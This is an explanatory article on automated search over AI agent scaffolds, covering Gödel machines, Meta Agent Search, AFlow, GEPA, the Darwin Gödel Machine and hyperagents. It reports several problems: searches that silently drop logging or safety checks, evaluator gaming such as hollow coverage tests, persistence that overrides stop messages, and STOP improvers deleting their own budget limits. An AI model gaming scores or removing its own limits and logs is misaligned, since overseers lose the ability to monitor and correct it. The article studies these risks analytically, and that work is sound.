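# Automated search over agent designs and what it selects for

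## What it means to search over agent designs

Automated search over agent designs uses a program to redesign AI agents and improve them. The program writes a changed version of an agent, runs it on a set of test tasks, scores it, and builds further versions on the ones that score well. Large language models made this practical because the same kind of model can drive the agent and write the code for the next version. Coding agents are a common subject because a test suite can score them without a human judge.

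A search over agent designs changes more about an agent than its score. It can alter how long the agent keeps trying after a failure, what records it leaves behind, or which checks it runs before it acts, whether or not anyone measures these behaviors. Two agents that solve the same share of tasks may differ in any of them.

### An agent and its scaffold

A language model alone only turns text into more text. To repair a program, it needs ordinary software that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. An *agent* is a language model together with the code that lets it act over many steps. Everything around the model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow, checks) is the *scaffold*, also called a harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during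 training, and Σ is the scaffold. The paper divides Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and counts safety constraints as part of the control logic. Rules that limit an agent can therefore be in the same editable code as the features that make it useful.

The AI company Anthropic published a small coding agent of this sort, built for a 2024 version of its Claude model. It consists of the model, a shell tool, an edit tool and a prompt. The shell tool takes one argument, the command to run, and has a written description for the model, which includes the fact that the model has no internet access. The edit tool shows, creates and changes files. It changes a file by replacing one string with another, but only when the old string occurs exactly once; otherwise it returns an error message and the model can try again. The prompt suggests a way of working without prescribing the steps.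 A short piece of code sends the model the text so far, runs any tool call the model returns, appends the result, and repeats until the model stops or the text exceeds the 200,000 tokens (word fragments) that the model can take in.

On one task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, this agent took 12 steps. It looked through the project's files, wrote and ran a script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its fix. Tests that the agent could not see then graded the fix. Some other tasks took more than 100 turns, and the agent often submitted work that then failed the hidden tests.

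Anthropic reports that SWE-bench scores can vary significantly between scaffolds built around the same model, and its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and scaffold together. Anthropic's engineers developed their own scaffold partly by trial and error. They saw that the model sometimes got relative file paths wrong after changing directory, so they made the tool require absolute ones. They also tried several ways of specifying an edit and kept string replacement because it was the most reliable. In automated search, a program does this kind of trial and error.

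### The loop and its parts

The search starts from one design, here the small coding agent. A *proposer*, the model or agent that writes new designs (also called the meta agent in papers), reads the agent's code and perhaps records of tasks it failed. It then writes a modified version, such as one with an extra tool for finding a function by name. The search program runs this version on the *search set*, the tasks whose scores steer the search, and computes a score, most simply the share of tasks solved. An *acceptance gate*, the rule that decides whether to keep a new design, compares that score with some standard. Designs that pass go into an *archive*, the stored collection of earlier designs, and a *parent selection* rule picks one of them to modify next. The cycle repeats for dozens or hundreds of rounds. A careful experimenter also keeps back a *held-out set* of tasks, which play no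 part in the search and are used to check its result.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the cycle in one line:

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

Here Πⱼ is the current agent, τⱼ the record of what it did on a task, rⱼ the feedback it received, and f the rule that produces the next agent from these three. The aim is to choose f to maximize a utility function U summed over the sequence of tasks. U may combine accuracy with completion time or robustness. Someone has to specify U, and anything they leave out has no direct influence on which agents the search keeps.

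Searches can differ in every part of the loop. The proposer can stay fixed, or the agent can act as its own proposer and edit its own code, which makes it a *self-referential agent*. The gate can admit only clear improvements or any design that still runs. Some searches store every design, while others keep only the latest. Some also subtract a penalty for computing cost from the score. Most of the systems use a *frozen model*, whose weights θ do not change during the search, so only Σ varies. Others retrain the model as well. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and more lasting.

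### From proof to test

Programs that modify themselves are older than language models. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could alter and test its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues it depended heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and co-workers developed the success-story algorithm, which undid a learner's changes to itself when they failed to raise its long-term rate of reward.

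Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, then proposed a far stricter gate. The machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with two routines. One acts in the world by any ordinary method. The other searches systematically for a pair consisting of a candidate rewrite of the machine's program and a mathematical proof about that rewrite. The proof has to start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known of the environment, and a utility function. In the standard case utility is the expected sum of rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life:

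u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The machine must prove that switching to the rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Once the search finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is means letting the search continue, so the value of that option already accounts for any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that each accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial proof search method.

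A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limits on time and memory rule out proofs of many more. The difficulty is more basic for agents built on language models, because no one has axioms from which to prove how a design change will affect them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a coding agent looks likely to benefit from more tools, but the effect depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained, and a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system, which begins from a shell-and-edit agent much like the one above, therefore replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

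The proofs Schmidhuber had in mind cover everything the axioms describe, up to the end of the machine's life, whereas a score covers only the tasks in the search set, on the runs that took place. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A score also compares a new design only with existing ones, not with what further searching might have found. However, the Gödel machine offers no more protection than a benchmark against a badly chosen objective. Its proofs concern the utility function as written, so it will make changes that provably increase that utility even when they are not what its designers wanted.

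### Selection for and selection of

When a test decides which designs survive, we can ask which of their features caused them to survive. Philosophers of biology distinguish these features from ones that merely accompany them. The best-known illustration is a child's toy that Elliott Sober described in 1984 and discussed again in a reply to critics, Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. The toy contains balls and a stack of disks with holes in them, large holes in the top disk and smaller ones further down. The largest balls are red, the middle-sized ones yellow and the smallest green. When the toy is shaken, the green balls end up at the bottom because they are small. Their color makes no difference, even though being green correlates perfectly with reaching the bottom.

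In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* small size and selection *of* green balls. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection for a trait as occurring when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait as occurring when organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. The definitions apply to agents if "survive and reproduce" becomes "pass the gate and serve as a parent".

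Suppose the small coding agent's scaffold writes each shell command to a log file for people to read. The proposer rewrites the function that runs commands so that it retries after a failed attempt, but drops the line that does the logging. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent can recognize a success, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds half the time would reach 87.5 percent with three attempts. (The gain would be smaller on SWE-bench, because the agent cannot see the tests used for scoring and has to rely on its own check.) The score goes up, so the gate keeps the new file. There was selection for the retry loop, because it raised the score, and selection of the missing log line only because it was part of the same rewrite.

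Biologists separate the two cases by experiment. When two genes always occur together, Sober explains, a laboratory can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how the organisms fare. Reading the edited code does not settle the matter here either, so the equivalent is to run four scaffolds, one with both the loop and the log, one with only the loop, one with only the log, and one with neither. If restoring the log leaves the score unchanged, the deletion was kept only because it came with the loop. But deleting the line might itself have raised the score if the log's contents were filling up the text that the model reads, or if the score included a penalty on length.

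Biology also has two ways for a trait to spread without itself being selected for, and the difference matters in practice. In the first, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so selection for the useful one also spreads a neutral or even harmful neighbor. The missing log line is like that, and an engineer can put it back without lowering the score. In the second, a single gene has two effects. Similarly, a retry loop that repeats a failed command also repeats whatever else the command did before it failed, such as sending a message. Removing that effect means changing the retry loop itself, which is the feature that raised the score.

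Sober's 2010 paper answers the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who held that natural selection, being mindless, cannot favor one of two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that selection for a trait is causal, and that causes exist whether or not a mind identifies them. That seems right for agent search too. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument does describe a limit on the acceptance gate. The gate receives one number for a whole design, so it cannot keep the loop and reject the deletion until some variant has one without the other.

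Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that a toy like this sieve only removes things, whereas evolution depends on copying. In Luque's alternative, a blue ball makes two copies of itself in each generation and a red ball makes one. Starting from one of each, the sixth generation has 243 blue balls and 32 red, even though no ball has been removed. An archive that never discards a design can select in the same way, through its rule for choosing parents. Copying also preserves accidents. Every descendant of the scaffold without a log also lacks one unless a later edit happens to restore it, and the same is true of a lost safety check.

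### Scores as targets, and tendencies nobody chose

The search selects for a higher measured score, which may not reflect what the score was meant to measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is now known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. The measure may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. Hard optimization may push into a range where the correlation no longer holds. The measure may be a symptom of the goal and not a cause of it, or someone may exploit it deliberately. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes an agent told to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, which writes tests that run the lines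 without checking the logic. Raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called *evaluator gaming*, reward hacking or objective hacking. In a design search this can happen without any agent planning it, because a scaffold that exploits a flaw in the grader by accident gets the same score as one built to do so, and the gate keeps either.

Useful-looking behavior can build up in the same unplanned way. Suppose the small coding agent's model by default reports failure after one unsuccessful attempt. One round of the search adds three retries. A later round raises the limit to ten because a few tasks are solved on the eighth attempt, and another adds a line to the prompt telling the model to exhaust the alternatives before reporting a problem. Each change raises the score a little. The resulting agent presses on through errors, perhaps including an error message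 meant to make it stop, although the people who set up the search asked only for repaired bugs. The model's weights haven't changed, and it would still give up early in its original scaffold. The persistence comes from the combination of model and new scaffold, and it grew because it raised the score on the tasks.

A capable proposer that reads failure logs may well have added each of those changes deliberately. But its reasons for allowing three retries and then ten did not address how the finished agent should behave where persistence does harm. The search would not have corrected that gap unless its tasks included cases where stopping was the right answer. Anthropic advises people who write tests for agents to cover situations where a behavior should occur and situations where it should not, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". For example, an agent tested only on whether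 it searches for information when it should can search every time without lowering its score.

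## Search by a fixed designer model

In the simplest kind of agent search, one model designs the agents, and its weights and instructions stay fixed throughout. It therefore tends to propose the same kinds of designs in round 30 as in round 1. Earlier rounds can affect later ones only through the text that the program shows the designer, usually earlier designs and their scores.

### Meta Agent Search

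*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, which much later work uses as its baseline. The proposer was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues gave the proposer a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. To define an agent, the proposer writes a single Python function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. That function may call the model many times with different prompts, run code, or hold a vote among several answers. The proposer doesn't write the framework or the scoring code.

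1. The program builds a prompt from a description of the benchmark, the framework code and the whole archive, with every earlier design and its score. The archive starts with hand-designed agents such as Chain-of-Thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and LLM Debate, in which several copies of a model argue. The prompt asks for "interestingly new agents" that maximize the score, and encourages the proposer to draw on academic papers.
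2. The proposer writes out its idea, a name for the agent, and the code of the "forward" function.
3. It then reviews its own work twice. In the first review it judges whether the design differs from those in the archive, looks for mistakes and suggests improvements. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors.
4. The program runs the agent on the search set. If the code crashes, the proposer reads the error message and tries a repair, up to five times.
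5. The agent enters the archive with its score, however low, and the next round begins.

There is no acceptance gate on performance. A poor design remains in the prompt as one more example for the proposer to read.

After 30 rounds of search on each of four benchmarks, Hu and colleagues tested the best agents on held-out questions. On reading comprehension, the agent found by search scored 79.4 out of 100, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed one. On grade-school mathematics in several languages, it got 53.4 percent right, against 39.0. The gains were smaller on a multi-subject test (69.6 against 65.9) and on graduate-level science (34.6 against 31.6), and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped on both. On easy puzzles from ARC, a test of inferring rules from colored grids, accuracy rose from 8.0 to 13.7 percent after 25 rounds.

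The search's winning ARC agent writes five candidate programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. It then collects "human-like" feedback on each, asks three simulated experts for comments on efficiency, readability and simplicity, refines each program three times, and combines the best three. That can take 41 model calls for one puzzle. In the published code, a step meant to remove redundancy from the feedback splits it into words and discards duplicates, so the refining model receives the experts' advice as unordered words. The agent still had the best score, but the score covers the whole function, so it can't show whether the simulated experts contributed anything beyond the five attempts and the example tests.

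### What each search may change

Meta Agent Search lets the proposer write almost any control flow. Later systems restricted the control flow in different ways to make the search more efficient.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, search over workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls joined by code. The model, its temperature (the randomness of its output) and the output format stay constant. The prompts and the connecting code may change, and the proposer can insert ready-made operators such as "Ensemble" or "Review and Revise". AFlow keeps its designs in a tree where each node is a complete workflow, using a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It picks the next workflow to modify from the top scorers and the blank starting template, with probability

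P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of workflow i, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. A fifth of the probability is thus spread evenly and the rest favors high scores. The proposer makes one change, after reading which earlier changes to the same workflow helped and which hurt. The program runs the result five times on the search set and records the outcome with the parent. Over six benchmarks the workflows averaged 80.3, against 76.0 for the best hand-designed method and 72.8 for a plain call to the same model. One 20-round search cost about $44 in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). Work on workflow search has continued, for instance in *HierFlow* (2026), which runs a small tree search for each subtask, and *FlowScout* (2026), which uses records of past tasks to guide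 its search over graphs of model and tool calls.

*AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into four modules: planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. The modules extracted from 16 published agents allow 1,050 combinations. The code inside a module can change, but its inputs and outputs are fixed, so any planning module works with any memory module. The search alternates between writing new modules and recombining existing ones. It tests agents with new modules on real tasks. For recombinations, a language model only predicts the score from past results, at about 0.025 percent of the cost of a full test on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The best agent found for ALFWorld succeeded on 69.5 percent of tasks, compared with 56.7 percent for the best hand-designed agent.

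*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agentic supernet", a set of operators, such as debate or step-by-step reasoning, with a probability for using each at every layer. Instead of using one best design for all questions, a small controller network samples a design for each question, stopping early if the question appears easy. Training adjusts the probabilities numerically, using an objective that includes a cost term, while a language model rewrites the operators' prompts and structure. The designs must be layered and have no loops. They cost 6 to 45 percent as much to run as earlier multi-agent systems and scored between 0.54 and 11.82 percent higher.

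GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes only prompts, including any safety instructions in them. It runs the current system on a few tasks, then gives a language model a record of the run and written feedback such as compiler errors. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to the pool. GEPA chooses which candidate to modify next from those with the best score on at least one task, and it is more likely to choose a candidate that leads on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it is the only one that solves an unusual task.

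These limits also determine what a search can damage. GEPA can't delete a logging line from a tool's code, because it never edits that code. The proposer in Meta Agent Search writes each "forward" function from scratch, so any check in an earlier function is lost unless the proposer writes it again.

### What the designer contributes before any scoring

Scores can only guide a search among the designs that the proposer generates. The language model has even more influence in AgentSquare, because a recombination it rates poorly never runs on a real task. The building blocks also matter. Shang and colleagues found that randomly combining existing modules beat Meta Agent Search on four of six benchmarks, including ALFWorld (62.0 versus 54.3 percent).

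Zhang and colleagues also reran Meta Agent Search to compare it with AFlow. The Meta Agent Search designs averaged 67.2, below the 72.8 of a plain model call. This result deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor's rerun, but Zhang and colleagues gave a specific explanation, which is that the growing list of past designs guides the proposer poorly.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this directly in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by running the same kind of search in three versions that differed only in what the proposer saw. In the cumulative version, it saw every earlier design, as in Hu and colleagues' search. In the parallel version, it saw only the seven hand-designed agents the search started from, even in round 30. In the evolutionary version, it saw the seven best designs so far. El and colleagues tested the best agent from each search on held-out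 questions and averaged the results over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Multilingual mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Multi-subject test | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

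The proposer did worse when shown all of its earlier work than when shown none of it. Most of that gap comes from mathematics, and with three runs the smaller differences could easily be noise. The evolutionary version did best on the search set but had no clear advantage on held-out questions, and its agents behaved more alike than those of the parallel version. I would conclude only that this proposer made little use of feedback, not that feedback is useless. Much of the improvement came from asking a capable model for many designs and keeping the best one.

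The starting examples also affect the results. When Hu and colleagues ran their search with an empty archive, the mathematics score rose from 53.4 to 67.5 percent, while reading comprehension fell from 79.4 to 73.9. They suggest that without familiar patterns, the proposer explored more varied ways of reasoning about mathematics.

### When a searched design repays its cost

Hu and colleagues spent about $500 on a search for ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks, mostly on running candidate agents. El and colleagues found that agents found by search cost more per question on average than hand-designed ones, and that those from the cumulative version of the search cost the most.

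They then asked how many questions an agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, falls below that of the best starting agent. Let F be the cost of the search, c₁ and c₀ the running cost per question of the searched and starting agents, and a₁ and a₀ the shares they answer correctly. The searched agent becomes cheaper when

n > F / (c₀ · a₁/a₀ − c₁)

provided the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, the searched agent already costs at least as much per correct answer before anyone counts the search, and no amount of use will repay it. In the experiments, the parallel version broke even at about 15,000 questions on reading comprehension and on the multi-subject test. On the other two benchmarks, and with the other two versions, the search never paid for itself.

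This calculation values every correct answer equally and does not penalize wrong ones. Someone who would lose a lot from errors might reasonably pay more per correct answer to reduce them. The prices are also for models that have since been replaced, though cheaper models reduce the cost of hand-designed agents too.

### Scaffold search in 2026

By 2026, the searches had moved from question answering to long tasks that agents work through with tools. The designer was often the same frozen model that did the tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a framework paper from November 2026, cites scaffold searches for robots, graphical interfaces and planning.

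*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a minimal scaffold with file and shell tools. A program groups the agent's failures by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The model may change only declared parts of the scaffold, such as instructions, tools and runtime limits. A gate accepts an edit if it raises the number of passes on at least one of two groups of tasks and lowers it on neither. The tests used subsets of Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) and AppWorld (tasks across several applications).

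| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

All figures are percentages of attempts passed, over both groups of tasks. The gate uses scores on the second group to choose edits, so that group belongs to the search set in the sense used here, and its gains are not an independent check. The paper calls it "held-out" because the proposer never sees its records. Some of the gains are also tiny. GLM-5's rise from 48.5 to 50.0 percent on the second group of SWE-bench tasks is one extra success in 66 attempts.

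The accepted edits fit the benchmarks closely. Under one edit, Qwen3.5 must immediately create any missing file that causes a tool call to fail, with the warning that "Failure to create the artifact is a terminal failure." This is good advice on a benchmark that checks for output files, but in ordinary work a missing file may mean that the agent is in the wrong directory or should ask someone.

A frozen model also limits what a new scaffold can achieve. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview redesign its own scaffold for text-based games. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI and 33.0 on Crafter, but not at all on the much harder NetHack. The model used extended reasoning when redesigning the scaffold but not when playing, so part of the gain may come from scaffolds that restore some of the missing reasoning.

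In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave newer models far more freedom. Each model began with a 49-line scaffold and could rewrite any of it over five rounds, reading the records of 60 new tasks each time. On held-out tasks, which were not used in the search, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.7 to 60.6 percent, about level with the 59.6 percent it reached in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. GLM-5.3 rose from 53.8 to 59.0 percent. Despite this freedom, all four models in the study made much the same changes within two rounds. They cut off overlong outputs, set time limits on commands and shortened the conversation history. None added the skills, memory or subagents that Xu's prompt had mentioned as possibilities.

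The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made its scaffold worse, and its average fell from 46.5 to 37.2 percent. When the scaffold shortened the history, it deleted information the agent still needed, including users' requests, so the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna interpreted the long runs as useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 to 48,000 characters. Xu's gate checked only that a new version ran and stayed within its editing limits, so it did not stop the decline. Luna's own history was shortened in the same way while it redesigned the scaffold, because in Xu's setup the designer runs inside the code it is editing.

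## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that edits its own scaffold uses the edited version to write the next one. A better editing tool helps it fix bugs on the benchmark and later add features to itself. A bad edit hurts its work on the benchmark and also makes it less able to repair the mistake.

With a fixed designer, the rule that turns one agent and its score into the next agent never changes. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, write the self-referential case as an equation in which each round replaces both the agent π and the rule I:

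(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

Here g is the goal stated in words, such as solving mathematics problems as accurately as possible. The score r still measures only how well π does its tasks, and nothing measures I directly. Whether I improves depends on how closely skill at the tasks correlates with skill at redesigning agents.

### What the first systems could edit

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied the idea to a short program, the "improver". It takes a piece of code and a utility function, asks a language model for several better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest utility. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as input. Its own utility is then the average result it achieves on a set of tasks D:

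û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

where s is the starting solution to a task, u the utility function for that task, and L the language model. Each round runs the current improver on its own source code, Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L). STOP can edit only the improver. The model, the tasks and the utility functions stay fixed.

The main test was a puzzle in which a program must learn, from partly mislabeled examples, whether a hidden subset of ten bits contains an odd number of ones. Average performance rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-4 wrote known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing into the improver. One of the resulting improvers beat the original on five other tasks without further changes, raising the score on random logic problems from 21.2 to 75.1 percent, but on an assignment problem only from 20.6 to 22.1.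 Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver that does better on such tasks need not be better at improving itself. When the researchers put limits on the improver's budget in its prompt, later versions deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits to the description of the utility function, which the improver could not edit.

Gödel Agent edits its own program while it is running. It can read its functions in memory, replace them, test the result and start another round. It can also replace the function that decides what to change. With GPT-3.5 doing the tasks, it scored 64.2 percent on multilingual mathematics, against 53.4 for Meta Agent Search, and was ahead by 1.5 points or less on the other three benchmarks. The agent's ability to rewrite itself may not explain even the large gain in mathematics, since Hu and colleagues reached 67.5 percent there with a fixed designer, just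 by starting from an empty archive.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) argue in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that neither system is a coding agent in the usual sense. Gödel Agent changes small parts of itself with special-purpose tools and was scored on reading, reasoning and mathematics. Their own system, SICA, is a full coding agent that can change any of its Python code. The proposer is the best agent so far, judged on accuracy, cost and speed. It studies the archive, chooses an improvement and implements it. The editable code includes an overseer, a model that reviews the agent's activity every 30 seconds and can cancel its work if it gets stuck or strays from the task.

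Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent. The rise was uneven, and the score was 47 percent in round 9 but 27 percent in round 13. SICA improved very little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The starting agent averaged 76 percent on these two tests, although o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model it could consult, scored 87 and 79 percent respectively by itself. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning steps in the scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

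### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues also edits a coding agent's whole codebase, but it can return to any earlier working version. The first agent runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has a shell tool and a file tool that can only show or overwrite entire files. Each round has five steps.

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive, favoring high scorers with few working offspring.
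2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with its attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent receives this request as a coding task, with its own source code as the project to change. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 percent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
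5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Because o1 is given the hidden tests, it could propose changes that contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues prompted it for improvements that would help on any project, and they found no memorized solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent. OpenHands, a leading hand-designed open-source agent, solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the search raised the score from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on 50 tasks. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

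Six changes lead from the first SWE-bench agent to the best one:

- It checks whether its fix is empty or touches only test files, and if so tries again, up to three attempts in all.
- It can view selected lines of a file.
- It edits by replacing a string that occurs exactly once, the same rule that Anthropic's engineers had settled on by hand.
- When the conversation grows too long for the model, it summarizes the older part.
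- It writes up to three candidate fixes, runs existing tests on each and keeps the best, using a model to choose between equals.
- Before each new attempt, it reads its earlier fixes and their test results.

All of these are ordinary software engineering, and a programmer could have written any of them. The search supplied the choice and the order.

These scores come from models that were current in early 2025. By August 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) could start with an agent that solved 68.3 percent of a 60-task SWE-bench subset before any search. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with public weights. The search raised this score to 78.3 percent, and the score on a Polyglot subset from 50.8 to 93.2 percent. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scaffold from the Polyglot search solved 96.9 percent of the full Polyglot benchmark, so the benchmark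 has little room left to show further gains.

### Is a better coder better at changing itself?

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on what they call a key assumption, that an agent scoring higher on coding benchmarks should be a better coder and therefore better at modifying its own code. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, presents this as a finding in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

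The main evidence comes from a control in which the first agent edited whichever agent the program picked in each of the 80 rounds, but never used the improvements itself. The best agents from this search reached 39.0 percent on SWE-bench and 28.0 percent on the Polyglot subset, compared with 50.0 and 38.0 percent when the agents rewrote themselves. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be luck.

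Zhang and colleagues also counted how many children could still edit code, which is a better measure of the proposer. In the full system, 41 of 80 could (51.3 percent), compared with 26 of 80 (32.5 percent) with the fixed proposer. Self-rewriting alone did not produce this difference, since the share was also 32.5 percent when agents rewrote themselves but the program kept only the latest working one.

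Modifying an agent involves choosing a change and implementing it, and coding benchmarks mainly test implementation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 chooses the changes using a fixed prompt, and the evolving agent only implements them. The control therefore supports a narrower claim than the assumption, namely that better coding agents are better at implementing changes to themselves that another model has chosen. The link between coding scores and skill at self-modification is even weaker in the Polyglot runs, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the code while o3-mini, which made no modifications, produced the scores.

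Liu and colleagues' results suggest that how a system chooses its edits matters a great deal. Their system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which succeeded the Darwin Gödel Machine and bases each edit on one failed attempt. They added two other kinds of evidence: the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, and attempts at one task by agents from two separate lines of descent. With the same number of test runs and edits, their system scored 93.2 percent on Polyglot, compared with 77.9 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench it scored 78.3 percent to 73.3, a difference of three tasks out of 60, and they acknowledge that their budget limited repeat runs. On Polyglot, their system also steers test runs toward tasks that some agent has already failed, so the added evidence may not explain the whole gain. But removing either kind of evidence lowered the Polyglot score, to 79.7 percent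 without the comparison across tasks and to 74.6 without the comparison across lines of descent.

### Making the proposer editable

Outside programming, the assumption is harder to defend. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but does not thereby become better at editing its own code. They drop the assumption by putting two agents into one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, and the meta agent (the proposer) can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

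The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. Its proposer has a shell tool, a file-editing tool and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it can read the archive and earlier results. The proposer has to work out what to change without a separate diagnosis by o1. It can alter prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the order of model calls, both in the task agent and in its own code. It cannot change the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

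On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 14.0 to 34.0 percent on the same Polyglot subset. They were also tested in two other fields. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. In the other, it wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. It practiced on walking and was then tested on a new goal, getting the robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 rounds.

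| Search | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original diagnosis prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by hand for these fields | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, proposer fixed at its first version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, editable proposer | 0.710 | 0.372 |

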